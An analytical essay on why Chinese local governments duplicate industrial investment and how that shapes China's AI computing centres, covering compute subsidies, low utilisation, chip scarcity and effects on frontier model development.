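Local officials take less political risk when they invest in industries that Beijing favours. In *Lan Xiaohuan on China's Local Government Competition and Overcapacity*, an excerpt from his popular book on the Chinese economy, the Fudan University economist notes that local governments may back such an industry even if it doesn't suit their area. If an AI park fails, the mayor can point to the national plan, which wouldn't excuse a failed investment in ceramics.

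Copying a rival offers similar protection, because if two competing cities both back AI and the market collapses, neither falls behind the other. Zhou's review describes a 2007 model by the economist Ruiming Liu in which officials who dislike risk and have limited information imitate their competitors.

Taxes also push cities towards the same industries. China collects much of its value-added tax where companies make goods, not where customers buy them, so a city gets revenue from a factory even if the factory sells everything elsewhere. *Local Protectionism and Regional Specialization* found that industries with high past tax and profit margins were less geographically concentrated, which is what one would expect if many governments each wanted such an industry and protected their own producers.

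Zhou doubts that revenue is the deeper motive, since it belongs to the government and not to the official. Zhou also points out that officials stayed just as keen on growth after a 1994 tax reform moved a larger share of revenue to Beijing. But that could also fit a revenue motive, because a city that has lost part of its income may try harder to attract new factories to make up the loss.

Short terms of office encourage local leaders to seek quick results. *贤能体制下官员的调动和选拔* (Jia, Yao and Zhang, 2013) studies transfers of city leaders from 2001 to 2008. It argues that the party learns more about officials' relative ability by moving them around, but that frequent moves also lead officials to plan less far ahead. Consistent with this, Zhou's review cites a study in which city spending on visible works such as roads and parks rose until a leader's third year and then fell, while spending on drains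 followed no such pattern.

Companies also have reasons to build early. Lan explains that local governments usually provide cheap land and loans while a project is under construction, and a company that waits may lose the offer if a new mayor withdraws it or gives it to a competitor. A company that builds early can still cut production later if demand is weak. As a result, many companies build at once.

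The resulting surplus can last for years because local governments are reluctant to let large employers fail. A bankruptcy would leave the mayor to deal with unemployed workers and angry creditors, and banks would have to admit their losses. Zhou described how the city of Changzhou tried to turn Tieben, a medium-sized private steelmaker, into a giant within a short time, partly through government loan guarantees. Economists had long associated such open-ended support with state-owned companies, but Zhou argued that promotion tournaments had extended it to private ones.

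Some overinvestment would happen even without competition between local governments, because nobody can predict demand exactly. Investors in every market economy sometimes build too much. Lan adds that investors in a developing country can see what richer countries already buy, so many of them put money into the same products, as happened with colour televisions and washing machines.

### Evidence from millions of policy documents

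In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) studied why cities choose the industries they do, using the same documents that showed how much industrial policy is local. They required language models to quote the passages behind their answers and confirmed that those passages appeared in the documents. They also combined several models' answers to the most important questions and checked a random sample of policies by hand. They then matched the policies to company data.

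Cities tended to favour industries in which they already specialised, and richer cities did this better than poorer ones. Cities also followed the choices of higher levels of government, most closely where the city was poor, where its leaders had few ties to their superiors, and where competition for promotion was fierce. This influence had been declining, but it has increased since 2013. New leaders also tended to bring the priorities of the last city they had run.

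Over time, cities targeted increasingly similar industries. Where cities in the same province had more similar policies, companies traded more within their own city and less with other cities, which Fang and colleagues interpret as protectionism. Part of this pattern may instead arise because cities that make the same things have less to sell each other.

Copying seems to have worked badly. According to Stanford SCCEI, cities that imitated early adopters attracted smaller and less productive companies, with lower revenues and profits. These cities also made less use of research support and were less likely to adapt policies to local strengths. Some may have been weaker to begin with, or have entered when the market was already crowded, so imitation may not fully explain these results.

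The same research suggests how overcapacity begins. Companies in supported industries received 6% more in subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to obtain long-term loans, and new companies entered those industries. Equity investment and support for research and industrial clusters were associated with higher productivity. Policies that encouraged many companies to enter, which tend to attract weaker ones, were associated with lower productivity. A city that offers cheap land to any company can therefore add a lot of capacity without making the industry more productive.

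*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traces the origin and spread of 115,679 distinct policies from 2004 to 2020, using 3.7 million documents and government reports. Of the policies that local governments carried out, 82% began locally. Almost three-quarters of those spread from one local government to another without any explicit action by Beijing.

They also found a break in 2013. The share of top-down policies in local governments' work rose by 40%, and local governments copied the details of central policies more than twice as often. Before 2013, officials who pioneered new policies were more likely to be promoted, but afterwards the advantage went to those who most actively carried out central policies. The shift coincided with Beijing's instruction not to judge leaders simply by economic growth, so officials may have kept competing as hard as before, but over how well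 they followed Beijing's policies.

Luo and colleagues compared industrial policies with each city's existing supply chains and with where private companies already preferred to invest. Top-down policies suited local conditions less well and did less to raise output, patents and exports.

They also found that officials competing for the same promotion avoided adopting each other's policies, apparently because doing so would add to the inventor's credit. This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that cities in the same province, whose leaders are often direct rivals, made increasingly similar choices. Both results could hold if officials mostly copy their superiors rather than each other. A mayor who takes an industry from the provincial plan gives no credit to a rival mayor, even if both cities end up with the same industry. Consistent with this explanation, cities followed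 their superiors most closely where competition for promotion was fiercest.

If so, Zhou's theory needs some adjustment. In the two-city example, officials choose AI to stop a rival from getting ahead, but in practice many may choose it to please the same superior. Both motives lead to the same duplication, but the remedies differ. A superior who caused the duplication by praising one industry could reduce it by praising several.

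### What happened in solar power

The solar industry is the standard example of the waste. By 2011 LDK, a solar manufacturer in the city of Xinyu, Jiangxi, employed 20,000 people and paid 1.4 billion yuan in taxes, 12% of the city's tax revenue. With the local government's support, it had borrowed far more from banks than its total assets were worth. It began to default in 2012. Lan recounts that local governments repeatedly put in more money and helped persuade banks to rescue it, but by 2016 it had debts of 51.6 billion yuan and assets of 13.7 billion. Creditors rejected a restructuring plan because it repaid too little, but the local court imposed it on them.

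The same boom produced strong companies. JinkoSolar started in Shangrao, another city in Jiangxi, and became one of the world's largest makers of solar panels. Chinese companies now produce more than 80% of the world's panels, and customers everywhere have benefited from the fall in prices.

Lan uses home appliances to explain how a glut can have this effect. Chinese manufacturers began with cheap, poor-quality products and fought price wars that drove many of them out of business. The survivors improved quickly and dominated the Chinese market within about two decades. Lan also credits the many small factories of the 1980s and 1990s with teaching farmers to do industrial work. AI data centres offer much less of that benefit because they employ few people once they are running.

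It is hard to say how much local duplication contributed to the success in solar, because manufacturers also had large markets abroad, and at home a national scheme supported the price of solar electricity. The support shrank over time, so companies knew they had to cut costs to survive. Lan thinks industrial policy works better when it supports competition rather than particular companies, and that inefficient companies must be able to go bankrupt. Local governments find both difficult, because even a policy for a whole industry means, at their level, helping particular local companies. But Wuxi and Shanghai handled the failures of their solar companies, Suntech and Chaori, in a way that was fairer to creditors, and the Supreme People's Court named both as model cases.

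### Whether duplication is a useful search

Defenders of duplication can argue that nobody knows in advance which company or method will succeed, so a country should try many at once. Lan argues similarly that the advantage of markets is trial and error among competitors, most of whom fail.

Making many attempts can look attractive because it raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of attempts. The chance of at least one success is therefore 64% with 20 attempts and 87% with 40.

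The second 20 attempts cost as much as the first 20 but add only 23 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, a little over a third of what the first 20 added. Suppose each attempt costs 1 billion yuan and the country needs only one success. The first 20 attempts are then worthwhile if a success is worth more than about 31 billion yuan, and the next 20 only if it is worth more than about 87 billion. AI may seem valuable enough to justify even the second 20.

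The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the attempts are independent. If the 40 attempts are really ten different ideas, each tried in the same way by four cities that succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success drops to 40%, which is lower than it would be with 20 independent attempts. If all 40 cities copy a single idea, the chance is 5%. The average number of successes is two in every case, but copying makes the successes come in groups.

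Cities rarely copy each other exactly. Four cities with the same plan will hire different engineers, and one may succeed through better execution. Their companies also compete on price, which was much of the benefit of copying in home appliances. But the evidence from policy documents suggests that cities' experiments have become less varied, because cities increasingly follow higher levels of government when choosing industries, and those that imitate others adapt less to local conditions.

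Local governments have had more success finding new methods of industrial policy than choosing which industries to support. Fang and colleagues found that richer regions were the first to use new policy tools, which other regions and higher levels of government later adopted. Luo and colleagues found that central direction helps good policies spread between rival regions, but they roughly estimated that this gain was smaller than the loss from imposing policies that didn't suit local conditions.

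### AI in the cities' plans

At a meeting on urban development in Beijing in July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that local governments' new projects were always the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked whether every province should be developing them. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, put the remarks on its front page, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025).

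Acting on this would be risky for a mayor if the rival city did not do the same. In the two-city example, an official who gives up AI while the rival keeps it goes from level with the rival to 5 behind, although the two cities together earn 7 more. Lu, Zhong and Lei (2026), in *激励与协调*, similarly argue that local governments' narrow, short-term choices are rational responses to the system rather than simple failures to carry out policy. They list converging industrial policies among the likely results.

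The cities have since published their plans for 2026 to 2030. Yicai's city research institute found that 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities (about 41%) named AI in them, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article by the Chinese blog 赛格大道. AI was only the 14th most commonly named industry. The "low-altitude economy", which includes drones and air taxis, was first with 257 cities, followed by advanced equipment with 217 and new materials with 212. Semiconductors were named by 113 cities.

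These figures show how many cities share the same ambitions, but not how much they will spend. A city can name AI because it wants local factories to use it, which they can do without duplicating other cities' investment, or because it hopes to attract a developer. Other cities may plan computing centres under a different heading. Many existing centres are partly idle.

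## How Chinese local governments subsidise computing power

Local governments have kept building intelligent computing centres even though many existing ones lack customers. In July 2026, for example, construction began on a 5.1-billion-yuan centre in Qingyang, a city in the north-western province of Gansu. According to 赛格大道, its first phase will have 8,860 racks, the cabinets that hold servers. China's National Bureau of Statistics puts the centre's planned capacity at 108,000 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That would add about 4.5% to the AI computing capacity China had in mid-2026.

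Projects like this begin with a national goal, which local officials turn into a target. The projects then need money from governments, banks or investors long before they have customers.

### From a national goal to a local target

Beijing wants computing power that foreign governments can't cut off. 赛格大道 argues that local officials pursued this goal by building computing centres because they needed something they could count and report to their superiors. Officials can count investment, racks and petaflops, but companies that rent computing power care more about the hourly price of a chip and how often the system breaks down. An official can therefore meet every target with a centre that few companies want to use.

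Chongqing's targets partly fit this description. In June 2026 the city government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* set a target of raising the AI computing power the city can allocate from 30,000 petaflops in 2025 to 100,000 in 2027. Some of it will come from centres in Xinjiang, in the far west. The plan also includes a target for demand, which is to increase the number of companies using computing power from 2,000 to 10,000. But none of its ten targets is for the utilisation rate, the share of installed computing power in use.

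Petaflop targets also measure only what chips can do in theory. A cluster of 1,000 chips with slow connections may do less real work than a well-tuned cluster of 200, according to Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026).

Much smaller places have similar ambitions. The first phase of Jiashan county's data centre has a capacity of 15,000 petaflops, Chen reports, which is half of what all of Chongqing could allocate in 2025. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a 1.5-billion-yuan centre. 赛格大道 counts 458 tenders related to intelligent computing centres in 2024.

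### Who pays for the building

Local governments and their financing vehicles, which are companies they own and borrow through, make up about 35% of investors in these centres, according to Sheng, Wang and Long (2026) in *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”*. They warn that some governments hope AI will replace property as a source of growth.

One source of money is the special bond, which a local government issues for particular projects and is meant to repay from those projects' earnings. In December 2024 the State Council's general office allowed governments to use special bonds as capital for computing projects. It also raised the share of its special bonds for construction that each province could use as project capital from 25% to 30%. Banks lend on top of this capital, so if a project must provide 20% of its cost as capital, 200 million yuan of bond money lets it borrow another 800 million.

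Some cities also use guidance funds. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi, has a 2-billion-yuan fund that has already invested 1.085 billion, mainly in power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin (2026). Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, has a 3-billion-yuan fund for AI, data and other information technology.

Subsidies have also attracted private investors, including companies with little experience of the business, according to *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) on the blog 科技四少. Experienced companies have lost money too. The data-centre company Sinnet added a record 26,000 racks in 2025 and lost about 759 million yuan. Only about 60% of its racks held equipment. In early 2026, work on a project in Guangzhou stopped after shareholders failed to pay in the money they had promised.

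A computing centre usually takes two to three years to build, and Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips about every year. Sheng and colleagues put the useful life of AI equipment at three to five years, so a centre that opens late or fills slowly may never earn back its cost. But Guo (2026) notes in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that buyers have valued certain high-end chips at 70% of their original price after five years. A city therefore takes a much bigger risk buying an unpopular chip than a popular one.

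### What compute vouchers pay for

Local governments use compute vouchers to bring in customers and attract AI companies to their cities. The money mostly comes from local budgets, and each company can claim up to a yearly limit. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and 20 million for vouchers that help pay for using AI models (Lian, 2026).

In spring 2026 Outlook (瞭望), a Xinhua weekly, investigated these schemes in *警惕算力招商内卷*. One southern city would pay a company up to 10 million yuan a year, while a provincial capital in the north-east would pay at most 1 million. Some large cities in the Yangtze delta, around Shanghai, covered half the bill, and companies could sometimes combine subsidies from several levels of government. Richer places issued most of the vouchers, so the poorer places that most need customers have the least money to subsidise them.

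Vouchers don't create demand where there is little. The magazine Outlook found a manufacturing city in the Yangtze delta that had copied its neighbours' scheme and could not give away all its vouchers. Another local government had built a large centre although local demand was less than a third of the centre's capacity. Officials told the magazine that they knew they should build within their means but were afraid of falling behind nearby cities.

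Unlike a voucher, which costs the city nothing if unclaimed, a computing centre costs money even when it is empty. A manager at a local state-owned firm told Outlook that the government wanted cheap computing power to attract companies, but private operators refused to supply it at that price, so the state firm had to. The subsidies went to the users, and the firm's income covered its running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment.

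Suppose an hour on one chip costs a firm owned by the local government 10 yuan, of which 6 is for running the centre and 4 is depreciation (the figures are invented). The firm charges 6 yuan. A start-up with a 50% voucher pays 3, the city pays 3, and the firm loses 4. The public has paid 7 of the 10 yuan, but only 3 appear in the voucher budget. The other 4 add to the firm's losses, which its lenders may eventually share.

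Low use greatly raises the running cost of each hour that customers use. Guancha recounts a Science and Technology Daily report on a centre of about 1,000 chips in a western city, which cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. If all 1,000 chips worked all year, running costs would be about 3.4 yuan per chip per hour. At 30% use, they would be about 11.4 yuan per chip for each hour used, excluding depreciation. The centre had equipment in fewer than half its racks, and its servers were less than 30% used.

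Jobs will not make up for the loss either. Sheng and colleagues estimate that a centre of this size needs only a few dozen people to maintain it.

Vouchers may still bring companies to a city, though often from another Chinese city. A software developer in Jiangsu told Outlook that it set up a joint venture in Shanghai because the city offered both computing subsidies and help with finding partners. A chip-design software firm moved its head office from Suzhou to Shanghai in early 2026, but its deputy general manager gave more credit to Shanghai's industry and its support for trial projects than to computing subsidies. Officials also worried that some companies open a branch just to collect the subsidies.

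### How much of the capacity is in use

By June 2026, China had more than 500 intelligent computing centres in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to 赛格大道, which cites the National Data Administration. The figure of nearly 400 may be out of date, because Sheng and colleagues give the same figure for November 2024, when only about 150 centres were open.

The growth in capacity is clearer. Xinhua reported 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. *万亿智算产业建设，核心要回归供需匹配本质* (Securities Times, 2026) reported 2.4 million at the end of June 2026, about 51% more.

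Estimates of how much of this capacity is in use range from about 20% to 58%, largely because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Original publisher |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | Average use of computing power in intelligent computing centres | Research institute of Inspur, a server maker |
| Just under 30% | Work done by AI chips, as a share of their rated capacity | A manager at Tencent Cloud |
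| 36.8% | Chip-hours used in 2025, as a share of those available | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute |
| About 58% | Racks with equipment in them, in data centres generally | 科智咨询, a consultancy |
| As low as 20% | Data centres of all kinds not standing idle | JPMorgan, citing an outside estimate that up to 80% may be idle |

The Tencent manager, Zhang Jin, explained the result by multiplying two averages. Chips are busy half the time and deliver 60% of their rated speed while busy, so they do 30% of the work they could in theory. By Zhang's figures, 50% of the computing power sits idle and another 20 percentage points are lost while the chips are working, although 科技四少 concludes that the full 70% sits idle.

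No centre could get close to 100% on this measure. According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), 40% to 50% of theoretical capacity is a good result for a cluster training a model, so 30% is still poor, but closer to a good result than it looks.

Several of these figures could describe the same centre. A centre with room for 1,000 chips might have installed 580, so its racks are 58% full. If customers are using 290 of those at any time, half the installed chips are busy. If those 290 run at 60% of their rated speed, the centre does 30% of the work that its installed chips could do in theory.

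CAICT's 36.8% is 1.4 billion chip-hours used divided by 3.8 billion available. Guo and Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) both treat it as the national rate, but about 430,000 chips would supply 3.8 billion hours in a year, and CAICT's report cites sales of more than 2.7 million AI chips in China in 2024 alone. Unless CAICT counts chips in a larger standard unit, its figure covers only a small part of the national stock and may well leave out many of the chips that large internet companies run for themselves.

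Guo also contrasts the 36.8% with a vacancy rate of about 1% in North American data centres. Vacancy normally means unrented space, so the 58% for racks would be a fairer comparison, though the gap would still be very large.

Use of computing power may have risen since 2025. Outlook put China's daily consumption of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, at 100 trillion at the end of that year, and TechNode reported more than 500 trillion by June 2026. The two counts may not cover the same companies, but demand seems to have grown much faster than capacity.

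### Why idle centres exist beside a shortage

While local centres look for customers, large AI companies are short of computing power. Alibaba's chief executive has said that hardly a chip in its cloud servers is idle, and Economic Daily reports that one leading model developer stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to its computing limit.

Guo finds that centres with chips from Nvidia or Huawei's Ascend line are generally full, while most of those with lesser-known brands are idle. Much of the difference is due to software. Developers write programs for a particular family of chips, and moving a model to a different family takes time and may introduce faults. A company may therefore refuse a cheap chip, even with a voucher.

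Location matters most for services that have to respond quickly. By Guo's figures, western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing capacity but only an estimated 11% of the demand, while the east has 55.9% of the capacity and 74% of the demand. Data from some regions takes up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai. CAICT puts the usual limit at about 50 milliseconds for a chatbot and 200 for image generation. A centre with a 100-millisecond delay would therefore be too slow for a chatbot, but it could generate images or train models, since training doesn't require instant responses.

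However, CAICT estimates that training the largest models requires clusters of at least 10,000 advanced chips, which must work together for weeks without serious interruption. A small local centre can't offer this. It can adapt an existing model for a hospital or factory, but it has to find enough customers for this work.

Timing adds to the mismatch. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, says that capacity runs short at peak hours and lies idle at others, and that prices don't vary enough to shift demand (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026).

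Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has most of what the idle centres lack. It has cheap power, is close to Beijing and has attracted large technology companies. Its data centre capacity has grown by less than the tenfold that 赛格大道 reports, because that comparison sets the 1.2 gigawatts in operation in 2025 against a figure of about 12.5 gigawatts for June 2026 that includes planned centres. Qingyang is also popular with large companies, so its new centre has better prospects than most.

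Local state-owned centres have generally done badly. In Guo's figures, most state-owned or western centres with around 1,000 chips have utilisation rates of 25% to 45% and lose money year after year, while the best centres of that size reach 60% to 85%. Good management can raise utilisation a lot. According to CAICT, the state-backed centre in Ningbo, a port city near Shanghai, has used more than 80% of its computing power since opening in 2023. A centre in Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, passed 80% utilisation within three months of offering popular Chinese models for tourism, schools and public services. Economic Daily describes another project where utilisation rose above 80% only after the original manufacturer's engineers came to work on site.

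### How Beijing has tried to control the building

Beijing's main plan for where to put computing centres, named "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2021, encourages companies to move work to the west if it needs a lot of energy and can tolerate delay. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026) reports that solar power there could cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 in parts of the east.

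The plan gave provinces a new reason to compete. Shaanxi was not chosen as a hub, but it built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one. Guizhou, which was chosen, has had mixed results. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, according to researchers cited in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). Guizhou also has one of the heaviest debt burdens in the country, though it borrowed for other things besides data centres.

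Beijing then tried to stop new building where existing centres were underused. The Strategist describes a requirement that data centres reach 60% utilisation, and a ban on new large centres in cities where existing ones operate below 50%. In the version that Sheng and colleagues cite, however, the 60% standard is only a recommended threshold for green data centres. It counts racks with equipment in them, so an operator could meet it by filling racks with servers that nobody uses.

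The central government has also made it harder for local governments and state-owned firms to get approval for computing centres. Outlook found that some local governments got round this by having private companies build or lease the centres and help attract other firms. It also found that state-owned firms elsewhere bought servers and rented them out locally without formally building a centre. A manager at one such firm said this avoided "window guidance", informal instructions from Chinese regulators, and left the firm owning valuable chips.

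Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips can make data centres harder to fill with customers. China requires state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, and in November 2025 it began offering electricity subsidies of up to 50% to centres that use them. The subsidies offset the cost of the extra power that less advanced chips need. They help centres with Huawei chips, which customers want anyway, but they can also persuade a city to buy a brand that few developers have software for.

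Beijing hopes to find users for idle chips through a national computing network, which would send work wherever there is spare capacity. Guo wrote in October 2026 that the network had connected 578 pools of computing power across all 31 provincial-level units. But connecting computing centres doesn't guarantee that they will find customers. A similar platform in the city of Wuxi had brought together 20 centres by 2025 but had served only 17 companies, for a total of about 24 million yuan. Chips from different makers also work poorly together, and Economic Daily notes that operators lack a trusted way to measure and settle what they owe each other.

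The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for the "orderly construction of computing infrastructure". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China interprets this as Beijing taking back control over where capacity goes (DigiChina *Forum*, 2026). In September 2026, Securities Times reported that authorities were approving projects that already had customer orders and bringing in specialist companies to run them. Its commentary the same day described checks on demand as "gradually becoming" a condition for state-funded projects, which suggests that some local governments did not yet apply them.

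In late August, Sheng and colleagues had proposed a stricter rule. Beijing would stop approving new centres in any area where utilisation fell below 40%, and would cut that area's special bonds for the following year. The proposal suggests that existing rules did not tie approval and funding to actual use.

Money for new centres remains plentiful. The central government's planning agency has cited an estimate that the national computing network will attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030. Bank of China and its partners have promised at least 300 billion yuan in financing for the industry, including support for 100 major centres.

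## Whether local competition speeds up AI development in China

Local governments can add computing centres without speeding up AI development, because many centres are partly idle. Faster development can mean more capable frontier models, more AI firms, or quicker adoption by businesses and the public. Local governments seem to have done most to increase the number of AI firms. They have done much less for frontier models, where a shortage of advanced chips limits what their money can buy.

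### Who pays for China's strongest models

*China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models are about seven months behind the leading US ones. Four of the companies closest to the frontier are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. Of these, only Zhipu has clearly received a large part of a year's funding from city governments.

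DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 but took no outside investment until June 2026. Until then, its money came from a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs. Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that Liang put in a controlling share of the first round, and that the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

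State investors contributed 2% of that round, but 27% of a second one in October, which raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). These figures come from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi's summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, which all belong to the central government. Company registration records list no city fund among the second-round investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

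Alibaba pays for its own computing power. Its capital spending, most of it on cloud computing and data centres, rose from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion in the year to March 2026. Moonshot set out to raise $1 billion to $2 billion in mid-2026 and raised $3.5 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Moonshot's K3 model came close to the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official accused the company of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. US export rules would also have kept those chips from any city's computing centre.

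Cities competed openly to invest in Zhipu. Reuters reported in March 2025 that, within a month, Chengdu had invested 300 million yuan, a Zhuhai state company had invested 500 million, and a Hangzhou city fund had joined a 1 billion yuan round. By July, investors linked to Beijing, Shanghai and those three cities had supplied 3 billion yuan ($419 million), according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*.

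That was as much as Zhipu had raised in December 2024, so the money may well have helped the company train its next models sooner. But Zhipu already had Tencent, Alibaba and several large venture capital firms as shareholders, and some of them might have invested if the cities had not. The sum is also small by frontier standards, since Alibaba's capital spending in one year was 42 times as much.

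Local governments have probably helped the large companies more by making it easy to build data centres than by funding them. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that China routinely completes 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months, with little trouble over power, labour or protests. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all the space it occupies. A city that provides land and electricity quickly can therefore help an AI developer that takes none of its money.

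### Why scarce chips limit what local money can buy

A data centre built quickly is of little use until its chips arrive. Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimate that its computing power equals that of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common yardstick, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

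Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, is about 14 times as large as Horinger. Horinger is roughly as large as the world's biggest AI data centre was in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the size of the biggest has doubled every seven months since then.

Horinger is held back by a lack of powerful chips, not by energy or land. Huawei's 910C chip is about three-quarters as powerful as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newest widely sold chips are about two and a half times as powerful as the H100. Huawei also can't make enough chips. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

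Zhipu's own data centre points to the same problem. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Zhipu finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Yet in a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, where the AI buildings can supply 286 megawatts. Much of the Zhipu site's capacity therefore probably has no chips yet.

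When supply is this tight, extra money mostly raises prices. During the four months of DeepSeek's second round, the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. If 1,000 such servers reached China and cities gave buyers another 1 billion yuan to spend on them, the price could rise by up to 1 million yuan per server, and China would still have 1,000 servers.

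AI data centers are expensive to build, even at Huawei's prices. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the operating part of Huawei's Horinger campus cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the 3 billion yuan that five cities helped Zhipu raise would buy the equivalent of 5,300 H100s, less than 7% of Horinger's operating capacity.

Local competition could even slow frontier development if it scatters good chips among data centres too small to train a large model. This has probably done limited damage so far, because most of the idle chips are brands that frontier developers don't want.

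A city can still ease the shortage by helping to make chips. Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, was the main early backer of the memory maker CXMT, which has been gaining world market share. AI chips need a special fast memory, and Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, and the weaker performance of each Huawei chip to become the main limit after that. If CXMT supplies much of that memory, Hefei's investment could matter more to frontier AI than any city's computing centre, though it will have taken more than a decade.

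### What pooling idle chips would add

Since new chips are scarce, the idle ones in local centres look like an obvious source of extra computing power for training. A rough estimate of what they could add starts from China's total AI capacity of 2.4 million petaflops in mid-2026. An H100 performs about one petaflop at the precision China normally uses to count this capacity, so the total equals about 2.4 million H100s.

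| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of national capacity in centres that local governments back | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Share of that capacity standing idle | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| Share of idle capacity good enough to train large models | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Work that pooled chips do, compared with the same chips in one well-run cluster | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| Added training capacity, in H100 equivalents | About 700 | About 18,000 | About 265,000 |

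The high figure for local centres comes from local governments' 35% share of investors. It probably overstates their share of the chips, because many of their centres are small. The idle shares follow from the utilisation rates of such centres. The last two assumptions are judgements based on much weaker evidence.

The middle estimate is less than a quarter of the size of Horinger. If a third of China's capacity is used for training, pooling that amount would add about 2% to training capacity. The high estimate is more than three times the size of Horinger and would add about a third. However, it requires every assumption to be favourable, and it is still less than a quarter of the size of Colossus 2.

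Compatibility, the last of the four assumptions, affects the estimate most. Varying it alone moves the middle estimate from about 4,500 to 64,000. Varying chip quality moves it from 6,000 to 36,000, and varying the number of chips moves it from 9,000 to 32,000. The idle share makes little difference.

The low figure for compatibility is only 5% because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. Links between cities are far slower than those inside a building, and all the chips have to wait for the slowest one. Mixing brands makes this worse, and Epoch AI found that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of one of its models, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

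Chinese chips may still be able to train large models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. But Meituan describes a single large cluster, which is very different from 50 centres with 1,000 chips each.

Idle chips could help more by running models that developers have already trained. A chatbot needs only a few chips in one place to produce an answer, so compatibility between centres hardly matters. Without the assumption about compatibility, the middle estimate rises to about 91,000 H100 equivalents, more than Horinger's total. If developers moved everyday work to local centres, they could keep more of their best chips for training.

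### Local money and the number of AI firms

The evidence that local governments help AI firms grow is stronger. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial-recognition companies that won contracts from Chinese police forces. These contracts bring in income and can also give the companies access to surveillance video for training their software.

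To separate the effect of the data from the effect of winning government business, the researchers compared contracts from police forces with many cameras to contracts from forces with few, and looked at what companies produced before and after winning them. Companies with contracts from forces with many cameras later developed substantially more software for commercial customers. Both groups got government business, so the data probably explains much of the difference. The finding applies less well to today's frontier models, which learn mainly from text and code rather than police data.

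In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja et al., 2024), the same economists and Wenwei Peng examined government venture capital funds, which include the guidance funds that many cities run. They traced the money through up to four layers of intermediate funds to the companies that received it. From 2000 to 2023, government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms.

Private funds clustered in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds also invested in poorer ones where private investors were almost absent. Some of the firms that government funds supported might therefore never have found money elsewhere. Government funds also chose firms with weaker records. Before the investment, the average privately backed firm had produced three times as much software as the average government-backed one. Software output at government-backed firms then grew by around 500% by the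 end of 2023, faster than at privately backed firms.

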